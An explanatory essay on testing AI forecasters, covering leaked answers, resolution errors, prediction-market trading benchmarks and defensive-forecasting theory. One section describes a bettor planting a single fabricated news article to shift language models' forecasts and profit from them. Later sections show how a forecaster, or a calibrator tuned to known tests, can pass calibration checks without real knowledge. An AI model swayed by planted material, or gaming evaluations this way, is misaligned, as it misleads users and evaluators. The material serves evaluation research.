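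An evaluator who can't rule out leaks can still measure how much they might affect the scores. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recalculated its scores after dropping all suspicious questions, and again after replacing the forecasts on them with 0.5. Neither change made a material difference. Dropping questions needs care in a betting test, because web pages are more likely to report events that happened than events that didn't. Removing every question with a revealing page could therefore change the share of remaining questions that resolve "yes".

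### Questions selected after the fact

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years. After two years, perhaps seven have happened and the other 93 are still open. An evaluator who collects only resolved questions gets seven events priced at 30%, all of which happened. A bettor who stakes everything on "yes" each time multiplies their capital by 3.33 per question and has about 37 times the starting amount after three questions, even though every price was right.

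*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes this bias and its remedy. The remedy is to exclude every question scheduled to end after the data collection date, even if it has already resolved. In the example, this leaves no questions until the ten years are over.

The same selection can also help a forecaster that knows when the test takes place. If a test in 2025 includes an already resolved question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

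Questions written from news reports can also give away their answers, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. Nobody would ask in advance whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so the question suggests that one did. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such set of questions, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

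### Wrong and ambiguous resolutions

Automated systems increasingly resolve forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions. An expert checked 100 of the resolutions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. From these four errors, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

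Disputes are rarer on Polymarket, but they are concentrated in heavily traded markets. Mahrous found that 0.31% of 529,408 markets were formally disputed, and that these markets accounted for 8.6% of the group's trading volume. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets that named no identifiable source for the answer as for those settled by an automatic data feed.

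A few wrong resolutions can ruin a betting test if prices are near 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster correctly prices events at 0.99, and the resolver randomly reverses 2% of outcomes. The recorded frequency is then 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.970, and a bettor who bets as if the probability were 0.970 multiplies their capital by 20 after about 236 questions. At a price of 0.999, one event wrongly resolved "no" multiplies the same bettor's capital by about 30. At a price of 0.5, random reversals don't change the recorded frequency.

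Wrong resolutions also distort scores. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster that knows every true probability, where those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They show that if 2% of outcomes are reversed, the forecaster can improve its logarithmic score by keeping its forecasts away from 0 and 1, and that the best limits are 0.038 and 0.962.

The evaluator can protect the forecaster from wrong resolutions by adding a safety margin to the betting prices. If every resolution has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the probability of a recorded "yes" is within 0.02 of the true probability. The evaluator can therefore make the bettor buy at p + 0.02 and sell at p − 0.02, where p is the forecast. Ville's inequality then still limits the chance that the bettor makes a large profit against a flawless forecaster, but the test can no longer detect forecast errors of 0.02 or less.

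The alternative is to check resolutions by hand, which took Bosse and colleagues' expert 13 minutes per question on average. At that rate, 500 questions would take about 108 hours. An evaluator who can check only some resolutions should choose them at random or check both the bettor's largest gains and its largest losses. Checking only the gains would correct errors that hurt the forecaster but miss those that helped it.

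Some questions have no clear answer. On Polymarket, 0.4% of the markets that Mahrous studied ended in a 50–50 split, a cancellation or some other unusual settlement. The simplest way to handle such questions is to return the stakes, as long as the evaluator adopts this rule beforehand. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) also fixed its criteria in advance and excluded markets with unclear resolution rules.

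### Model updates during the test

A model update can introduce a leak during a test. The new version may have training data from after the questions opened, so asking it the old questions again turns a live test into a backtest. A change to a developer's hidden instructions to its model can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues cite reported instructions for Anthropic's Claude app that mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

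Storing the evidence lets evaluators test a new model on old questions. Bosse and colleagues saved web research for their questions in October 2025. When Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the year, they gave it the research that GPT-5 had collected and told it that the date was still October. This prevented answers from leaking through search, but the model could still have learned them in training unless its training cutoff was early enough.

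If the developer replaces the model, the bettor should keep the bets already placed and start a separate account with the new version. Otherwise a bettor that has learned the old version's errors may lose its capital by betting that the new version will repeat them, as happened with the Schwerin wind forecasts.

### A checklist for a valid run

1. Write down the rules for selecting questions, resolving them and returning stakes before collecting any prices.
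2. Include only questions whose scheduled end falls before the date of analysis, and count them all on that date.
3. Use questions that are still open when the model answers. In a backtest, use only questions that resolved after the latest release date among the models, and restrict searches to saved pages.
4. Record each price with the time, the model version and the evidence the model saw. Place the bet at the same time.
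5. Average the results of questions that are open together, and multiply only across batches that resolve in sequence or are known to be independent.
6. Estimate the resolver's error rate from a random sample checked by hand, and give the forecaster a margin at least that large.
7. Open a new account when the model changes, and include it in the total number of tests.

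## Judging forecasters by profit in prediction markets

In the tests so far, which we can call quoting tests, the model quotes prices and bettors trade at them. Many benchmarks instead use trading tests, in which the model trades on a prediction market, an exchange where people buy and sell tickets on future events.

The same forecast can fail a quoting test and pass a trading test. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the model forecasts 0.9 and the market price is 0.5. In a quoting test, a bettor sells tickets to the model at 0.90 and gains 0.30 per ticket on average. In a trading test, the model buys tickets at 0.50 and gains 0.10 per ticket on average. The model's forecast is worse than the market's, with an expected Brier score of 0.33 against 0.25, but the model still profits because it buys at a price below the event's true chance.

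In a trading test, the model is the bettor and the market is the forecaster being tested. If the market's prices are right, Ville's inequality implies that a bettor who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. Doing so is therefore strong evidence against the prices, but it doesn't show that the model's own probabilities are right. The result depends on the market as well as the model. If the prices are right, every trading strategy breaks even on average before costs, so the test can't tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

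### Why accuracy and profit come apart

Some markets run a real automated market maker, like the imaginary one in the logarithmic measure of incoherence. The version that corresponds to the Brier score raises the price by 0.5 for each full ticket sold. The largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead use order books, which are lists of offers from other traders. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first, so the cost depends on which offers are available.

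In the example, buying 0.8 of a ticket moves the automated market maker's price from 0.5 to 0.9, the model's forecast. The table compares that purchase with the same purchase from two order books.

| Market | Cost of 0.8 tickets | Average payout | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated market maker, price rising from 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Order book with all 0.8 tickets on offer at 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
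| Order book with 0.2 tickets at 0.50, 0.2 at 0.60 and 0.4 at 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

The loss to the automated market maker equals the gap between the two Brier scores. Trading on the same forecast makes a profit in the deep order book and a small loss in the thin one.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* extends the earlier identity between Brier scores and betting profits to trades that move the price. If a trader with forecast p buys 2(p − m) tickets on an event with market price m, then

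average profit = (market's Brier score − trader's Brier score) + (p − m)² − price impact.

The price impact is the extra amount the trader pays because the price rises above m during the purchase. With the automated market maker it always equals (p − m)², which is 0.16 here, so the last two terms cancel and profit measures accuracy. In a deep order book the price impact is close to zero, so the trader keeps the 0.16 as a bonus for disagreeing with the market. Other proper scoring rules have their own versions of the stake and the bonus.

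A forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money, because it may choose bad stakes. Suppose the market prices ten events at 0.50. For nine of them the model says 0.52, but the true chance is 0.45. For the tenth, the model correctly says 0.80. The model is more accurate than the market overall, because its advantage on the tenth event outweighs its slightly larger errors on the other nine. But if it buys one ticket on each event, it has an expected total loss of 0.45 on the nine and an expected gain of only 0.30 on the tenth. If it instead buys 2(p − m) tickets on each event, where p is its forecast and m is the market price, it has an expected loss of about 0.02 on the nine and an expected gain of 0.18 on the tenth.

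The paper proves that staking in this way is essentially the only strategy that makes a profit on average whenever the forecast is more accurate than the market's, provided the price impact doesn't exceed the bonus. Kelly stakes lack this guarantee, because the Kelly formula assumes the trader's own forecast is the truth.

Exchanges have reason to prefer order books, because an automated market maker needs a subsidy for every market and can't revise its prices when news breaks. Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. But an order book adds fees and a gap between buying and selling prices, so a forecaster who is only slightly better than the market may have no profitable trade.

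### Language models as traders

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on Polymarket questions, using news and order books recorded between 6 and 12 February 2026. Each model could skip a question or choose a side and state its confidence. *PolyBench* then simulated a purchase of up to $10, scaled by that confidence, from the offers in the recorded order book.

| Model (tested February 2026) | Correct choices | Return on money spent |
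|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Trinity-Large was wrong more often than right but lost only about half as much as GPT-OSS-120B. The share of correct choices does not reflect ticket prices, and a trader who pays 0.30 per ticket can be wrong most of the time and still profit.

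Luck could explain even the best result, which came from MiMo-V2-Flash. A few trades returned more than 1,000%, and the model's average return per trade was only about 0.02 standard deviations. If there were 5,100 independent trades, roughly the number of questions, that average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Profits from the same forecasts also shrank sharply when the researchers raised the maximum purchase towards $1,000, because larger orders used up the cheapest offers.

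*Prediction Arena* (2026) let models trade with real money. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report in *Foresight Arena* that all six models lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi over 57 days, whereas losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. They attribute the difference to factors other than forecasting skill.

Newer models did better in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, which used 94,453 archived forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The simulation used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that its trades would not move them, so its returns are optimistic. The table splits the returns of six models into the parts described above, using the most profitable prompt for each model.

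| Model (results published July 2026) | From accuracy relative to the market | From disagreement with the market | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 combinations were clearly more accurate than the market, and all five made clear profits. Another five made a profit despite being less accurate than the market. Of those in the table, only GPT-5.5's profit was clearly above zero.

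The researchers also gave $200 to Gemini 3 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return would have been 24%. The profit is weak evidence against Kalshi's prices because, under Ville's inequality, a trader with no advantage could have up to a 55% chance of reaching 1.8 times its starting capital at some point. The researchers say they were testing whether the strategy could survive real trading conditions, not trying to prove a reliable profit.

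### Forecasts without trades

A benchmark can use market questions without any trading. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, which scores models' probabilities for Kalshi questions against the outcomes. The test used 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, and 40% of them resolved "yes". Forecasting 0.4 on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

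| Model | Training data end | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2025 | 69.3% | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | October 2025 | 64.3% | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 65.7% | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | June 2025 | 67.1% | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | October 2025 | 65.3% | 0.433 |

Nel concludes that most of the models were worse than the constant forecast and that extra reasoning harmed calibration. But GPT-5.2 probably misinterpreted the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes", and instead stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. It gave a probability above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet 65% of its answers were correct. If its answers had matched those probabilities, it would have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time. On that reading it was still overconfident,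 but its average confidence of 80% exceeded its accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not the 39.5 that Nel reports. Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole range of probabilities, so part of its lead may come from following the instructions.

ForecastBench is an ongoing benchmark that takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the rest from data sets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. As of 11 August, it scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Higher scores are better, and always answering 0.5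 scores about 50.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. More recent contests also show near-parity. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

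A forecaster can match the best humans without beating the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entries as of 11 August and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on market questions. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a test without that correction.

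Dominus says the forecasters were compared with the price in their prompts, but the scores behind the count of 442 use the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so the count overstates how many entries failed to match the price they were given. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the price in the prompt would have.

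ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without that price. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecast worse. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, likewise finds almost no added information across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The profitable models in the July trading study suggest that some newer systems do add information, at least on the markets in that study.

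### Whether profit is a good score

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit mixes forecasting skill with timing, position size and appetite for risk. A trader who buys tickets on ten independent, near-certain events at a correct price of 0.99 has a 90% chance of finishing with a profit, even with no information beyond what the price already reflects. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only how the system selected trades, sized them and limited risk, which materially improved the results in a modest sample. Similarly, an academic study of market participants in general, quoted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that picking the right side and getting a good price are nearly independent skills, and that the second determines who profits.

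Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring a model by subtracting its Brier score from the market's. A model that copies the market scores 0, as it would by not trading, and bet sizes don't affect the score. They calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 about four times as many. This score is a better measure than profit for anyone who wants to know only how good the forecasts are.

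Profit has advantages for judging how a model acts. *Prediction Arena* makes models act on their beliefs, which matters because models often bet against their own stated probabilities. A developer who plans to let a model trade needs to know whether it sizes its bets sensibly, which a Brier score doesn't measure.

Markets also let anyone who spots a mistake earn money from it, including people with knowledge the evaluator lacks, whereas in an ordinary quoting test the evaluator has to think of the bettors in advance. But when a model only accepts other people's offers, these traders mostly correct the market's prices, which makes the model's task harder without directly testing its forecasts.

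In a quoting test, a model could post standing offers to buy and sell. Other traders would choose which of its prices to trade against and would gain whatever it lost. The evaluator would have to limit the size of the offers and update them quickly, or traders would profit from news that arrived after the forecast. A lack of losses would also be weak evidence of good forecasting in a market that few people watch.

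### Bettors who influence the forecast

Opponents with money at stake may try to cause errors as well as search for them. Many forecasting systems read the news before answering, and anyone can publish something that looks like news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found in November that a single fabricated article could change the forecasts of leading models and of systems modelled on two commercial forecasters. Models that had read the article usually abandoned forecasts that contradicted it.

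Average accuracy barely changed because the false articles improved forecasts when they happened to point towards the actual outcome and worsened them when they pointed away, and the two effects roughly cancelled. An evaluator who looks only at average accuracy would miss the manipulation, but a bettor who planted the article knows which forecasts it moved. If the fair price is 0.50 and a false report raises the forecaster's price to 0.80, the bettor can sell at 0.80 and gain 0.30 per ticket on average. By repeating this on new questions, the bettor could make unlimited gains against a forecaster that would have been reliable without the false reports.

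Ville's inequality does not apply here, because it requires each price to be right given everything the bettor knows, and this bettor knows that the report is false. The betting standard assumes that bettors respond to forecasts without influencing what the forecaster reads. An evaluator should therefore bar bettors from influencing the inputs, and measure resistance to manipulation separately by comparing the system's prices on the same questions with and without false material. The same precautions are needed when the market price is an input, because in a thinly traded market a bettor could push the price up with a small purchase and then sell to a model that follows it.

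## How a forecaster can pass without knowing anything

A forecaster can exploit what it knows about a bettor, just as a bettor can exploit what the forecaster reads by planting a false news story. Ville's inequality limits how often a forecaster with correct prices fails a betting test, but it doesn't limit how often an ignorant forecaster passes. If an ignorant forecaster knows how the bettor will bet, it can often guarantee that it passes, whatever the outcomes.

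### Finding a price at which the bettor gains nothing

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) proves this in a few lines. In each round, the bettor first commits to a rule S that gives a stake for every possible price. S(p) is the number of tickets to buy at price p, and it is negative for sales. The forecaster sees the rule and then states a price. Once the outcome is known, the bettor's capital changes by S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The only condition is that S must be continuous, so the stake never jumps as the price changes. The proof has three cases.

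1. *The stake is zero at some price.* The forecaster states that price, so there is no bet and the capital stays the same.
2. *The stake is positive at every price.* The forecaster states 1. The bettor then pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1, and can't gain.
3. *The stake is negative at every price.* The forecaster states 0. The bettor then sells tickets for nothing, and again can't gain.

No other case is possible, because a continuous stake that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. The bettor's capital therefore never rises above its starting value.

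Vovk and colleagues call this method defensive forecasting. It requires no knowledge of the events, and it works even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the price. The price is easy to calculate. If the stake is positive at a price of 0 and negative at 1, the forecaster checks its sign at 0.5, keeps the half of the range in which the sign changes, and repeats. Ten repetitions locate a suitable price to within 0.001.

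Adding bettors doesn't help if the forecaster knows all their rules. Suppose an evaluator divides capital of 1 equally among 18 bettors with continuous rules. Their combined stake is also continuous, so the forecaster can keep their total capital from exceeding 1. Since none of them can go into debt, no bettor can hold more than 18 times its initial share. Blaming a particular feature requires 360-fold growth.

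### Three bettors and the forecasts that defeat them

Suppose a bettor expects past frequencies to continue. If a fraction f of the earlier events happened, the bettor stakes

S(p) = f − p,

buying when the price is below the past frequency and selling when it is above. The stake is zero at p = f, so the forecaster states the past frequency every time and the bettor never trades.

Suppose that 70 of the first 100 events happen and none of the next 100 do. The forecaster's price is 0.70 at the start of the second hundred and still about 0.35 at the end. These prices are all much too high, but this bettor never bets against them. A bettor who staked everything against each event in the second hundred would have more than 30 times the starting capital after three rounds.

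Another bettor keeps a running total of outcomes minus prices and stakes that total, whatever the current price. When the total is positive, past prices were too low on balance, so the bettor buys and the forecaster states 1. When it is negative, the bettor sells and the forecaster states 0. When it is zero, any price is safe. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the forecaster can follow this strategy by stating 0 in the first round and then repeating the previous outcome. After T rounds, its average price is within 1/T of the frequency of the events.

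If the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, this forecaster is certain and wrong in every round after the first, so its Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible. Yet the bettor only loses money, because it buys a ticket for 1 before each event that fails to happen and buys nothing before each one that does.

A bettor who tests calibration is harder to satisfy. This bettor looks back at rounds with prices close to p and buys if the events in those rounds happened more often than their prices implied. As a formula,

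S(p) = Σᵢ w(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the weight w is 1 for equal prices and falls smoothly towards 0 as the prices move apart. Vovk and colleagues ran the forecaster that defeats this bettor on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its prices were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros, and the prices fell fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones followed, the prices rose again but lingered around 0.5 on the way. The forecaster had no information about the coin or about either change.

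### Sharp bets and random prices

The proof fails if the stake can jump. Suppose the bettor buys whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells otherwise, and each event happens exactly when its price is below 0.5. The bettor then wins every bet. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) shows that this bettor can double its capital every round, reaching 32 times the starting amount after five rounds. The forecaster can't avoid this by choosing a better rule, because the outcomes depend on the price it states. The argument goes back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

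Real events seldom respond to forecasts this way, though a widely published forecast of heavy traffic might keep enough drivers at home to clear the roads. Vovk and colleagues also object that such a bettor needs impossible precision. Against these outcomes, a defensive forecaster's prices get so close to 0.5 that nobody measuring them with finite precision can tell which side they are on. This objection doesn't apply to a language model that states prices to two decimals, because anyone can distinguish 0.49 from 0.50.

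Such a forecaster can limit a bettor's profit by randomising. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and the outcome can't depend on the toss. The bettor buys one ticket at 0.49 or sells one at 0.51. Whether or not the event happens, one of these bets gains 0.51 and the other loses 0.49, so the bettor's average gain is only 0.01. Prices closer together could make this average gain arbitrarily small.

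The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof based on the minimax theorem. If an opponent generates the outcomes by a random method the forecaster knows, the forecaster can calculate each event's probability, round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, and achieve a calibration error of at most about 1/k. Since the forecaster can do this for every such method, the minimax theorem guarantees a single random strategy that works against all of them, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one the opponent uses.

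Vovk and Shafer extended this result from calibration to any betting strategy that the bettor announces before each price. They proved that the bettor's capital can be at most a tiny percentage higher than that of an imaginary gambler who bets against the forecaster's random number generator. If the generator works properly, then by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the starting capital, and the bettor's chance is at most slightly higher. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can therefore pass the test almost as reliably as one whose prices are all correct.

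### Why ordinary tests share this weakness

Tests other than betting can also fail to expose an ignorant forecaster. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a result about tests that use only the stated forecasts and the outcomes and that meet two reasonable requirements. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, and it must pass correct forecasts with high probability, say 95%, whatever process generates the outcomes. For every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can use a randomized strategy that passes at least 95% of the time on every sequence of outcomes.

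The proof again starts with an opponent who chooses outcomes at random. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, it could state the correct probabilities and pass, because the test seldom fails correct forecasts. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a strategy that works without this knowledge, so any test that seldom fails experts can also be passed by a forecaster who knows nothing about how the outcomes are chosen.

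Switching to a scoring rule doesn't avoid the problem. An evaluator could require a forecaster's logarithmic score to match the best achievable one. But Foster and Vohra point out that the evaluator would need to know beforehand how unpredictable the events are.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass even when testing has no deadline and the evaluator can reject the forecaster at any time. This holds for any test that uses only the outcomes and forecasts so far, which includes the usual betting tests.

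Suppose a client pays 1 for forecasts and charges a penalty of 15 if a test with a 5% false alarm rate rejects them. An informed expert expects to gain 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.25 and accepts the contract. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can guarantee almost the same expected gain whatever happens, and so accepts it too. A penalty large enough to deter the ignorant forecaster would also deter the expert.

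### A test that demands a complete theory

In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) avoid this result by requiring the forecaster to submit a complete theory before the first outcome. The theory must give the probability of the next event after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes.

A simplified version shows why this helps. The evaluator uses the theory to find a cutoff, the earliest round for which the theory gives at most a 5% chance that the first event happens later. If the first event happens after the cutoff, the evaluator rejects the theory. A correct theory fails this test at most 5% of the time.

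The cutoff is round 5 if the theory gives each event an independent probability of 0.5, and round 29 if that probability is 0.1. A forecaster who picks one of these two theories at random is sure to fail if the first event happens in round 30. Using more theories only postpones the problem, because each theory has a finite cutoff. For any random strategy, a first event that comes late enough will refute nearly all the theories the forecaster might have picked.

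Forecasts made one round at a time don't give the evaluator enough information to run this test. If the first event happens in round 30, the cutoff still depends on the probability the theory assigned to the first event happening in round 50, which the forecaster will never have to state.

Olszewski and Sandroni's full test applies a similar idea to an infinite list of sequences. A correct theory passes the test with probability one. Every random strategy for choosing theories is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences.

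But a topologically large set can still have a tiny probability. In the simplified test, a forecaster who gives each event a chance of one in a million has a cutoff of about three million rounds, and avoids rejection if an event happens before then. Olszewski and Sandroni show that their test can reject an ignorant expert, which ordinary tests don't guarantee. They don't claim that rejection is likely, and they don't confidently recommend using the test.

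Foster and Vohra describe another test, by Al-Najjar and colleagues, which assumes that a forecaster can learn the process from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make sharp forecasts, and an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Fortnow and Vohra instead limited computing power, and found a quick test that would take an enormous amount of computation to fool.

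Another approach is to compare forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when its rival makes a given forecast, much like Foster and Hart's complete calibeating. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test if it doesn't know how the rival forecasts. But in a comparison meant to pick out the forecaster who knows the truth, both forecasters can still pass if neither knows it.

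### Better bettors force the forecaster to learn

How much a pass shows about a forecaster depends on how good the bettors are. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, a constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated but uninformative, as in Foster and Hart's rain example.

That forecast still has some use. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* proves that people can correctly predict their total gain if the forecasts are calibrated on every group of events that matter equally to them. A shop that loses the same amount on every rainy day can therefore use the constant forecast to plan its budget, but the forecast doesn't help someone decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella.

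A bettor who notices the alternation easily beats the constant forecast. If the bettor stakes everything on the pattern, their capital doubles every round and reaches 32 after five. A more cautious bettor could use Laplace's rule to learn the frequencies in odd and even rounds separately, and their capital would pass 20 in the tenth round.

The forecaster can stop this cautious bettor from profiting by copying its probabilities, because a Kelly bettor stakes nothing when the price equals its own probability. On the alternating sequence, the forecaster's prices are then 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, approaching 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even ones, so the forecaster has to learn the pattern to keep the bettor from profiting.

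The forecaster would learn nothing useful from the same bettor if the sequence were 0, 0, 1, 1, repeated. Half of the events in odd rounds happen, and so do half of those in even rounds, so the prices stay near 1/2, even though a bettor who remembers the last two outcomes can predict every event. Foster and Vohra use this sequence to argue that any finite set of checks may miss fairly simple patterns. A forecaster can satisfy every check that a computer program could perform, but this is guaranteed only in the long run, with no date by which the forecasts must be good.

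A forecaster can score almost as well as the best of its bettors by setting prices at which their bets cancel out. Suppose 100 rivals each start with capital of 1/100, state a probability for every question and place Kelly bets. Their bets cancel out when the forecaster's price equals the average of their probabilities, weighted by their current capital. If the forecaster always states that price, the bettors only win money from one another, so their total capital stays at 1 and no rival can grow its capital more than 100-fold. A rival's capital grows by its likelihood ratio against the forecaster, so the forecaster's total logarithmic score can be at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 below the best rival's, or less than 0.005 per question over 1,000 questions.

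Perdomo and Recht prove the same bound, and a similar one for the Brier score, where the gap to the best of N rivals is at most ln N/(2T) after T questions. They also show how to compete with the best linear combination of a set of features, which is known only at the end. None of these results requires assumptions about the outcomes.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, build a forecaster that defends against a class of simple prediction rules, each of which may be only slightly better than guessing. On every sequence, its Brier score nearly matches or beats that of the best weighted combination of the rules, and any shortfall shrinks as the number of rounds grows. If the forecaster's errors remain large, the rules were inadequate, in the sense that none does appreciably better than guessing when the evaluator weights each round by the size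 of the forecaster's error.

Noarov and Roth compared their method with established ones on four real data sets. It had the lowest Brier score on two and was within about 0.001 of the best on the other two, while maintaining one simple learner instead of a hundred or more.

### Bookkeeping or prediction?

Vovk and Shafer hesitate to call defensive forecasts predictions, because the method succeeds whatever happens. They suggest "descriptions of the past" instead. Perdomo and Recht accept that the method is bookkeeping, but defend it on the grounds that ordinary prediction is bookkeeping too. A basketball fan who uses a player's past success rate to forecast the next free throw is averaging old results. The average is a good forecast only if the player's form stays the same, and no calculation on the old results can establish that. Online gradient descent, a standard machine learning method,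 has the same kind of guarantee, relative to a chosen baseline.

This defence of the method is convincing. A forecaster that matches the best of 100 rivals is useful if one of them is good, no matter how the forecaster chose its prices. But the defence also implies that a pass alone doesn't show knowledge, because matching the best of 100 useless rivals is worthless.

Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example. Suppose a shop wants a daily number that sales will stay below 70% of the time. A forecaster can achieve exactly that frequency without looking at any sales figures by stating an impossibly high number on 70% of days and an impossibly low one on the rest. A bettor who checks only the overall frequency finds no fault, but one who looks at each day's forecast before betting wins every time.

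An evaluator should therefore report the forecaster's Brier score along with the result of the betting test. If a forecaster passes with a far better score than a constant forecast would get, it distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. If its score is no better, it may have passed only because the bettors lacked the information to profit from its forecasts.

### Models that know the bettors and models that don't

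Defensive forecasting requires knowing the bettors' rules and the outcomes of earlier rounds. A frozen language model that answers each question in a fresh session normally knows neither, so it can't pass this way. Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that for any randomized forecasting strategy, there is a valid test that will almost certainly reject it on some sequence of outcomes.

A model that doesn't respond to the bettors can still pass a weak test by always forecasting the overall frequency of the events, a single number it may have picked up in training. The remedy is to use bettors who know more about the questions.

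Keeping some bettors secret offers only limited protection. Foster and Vohra observe that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from a set of known tests and prepare for the whole set, provided it knows roughly how likely each test is. A developer could easily guess that an evaluator will check calibration, topics and time horizons, but would find it much harder to anticipate a rival model's forecasts.

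The objection is stronger for a system that developers have tuned on the bettors' tests. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a separate calibrator, a language model with about a billion parameters, that reads a question and another model's forecast and adjusts the forecast. It works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights are secret, and can be small because adjusting a forecast takes much less reasoning than making one. Good calibration after this step is therefore weak evidence about the larger model's reasoning. At the extreme, a calibrator could replace every forecast with the overall frequency, which would produce good calibration on similar questions but discard all the information in the larger model's forecasts. Training can also make a model's own forecasts coherent but uninformative.

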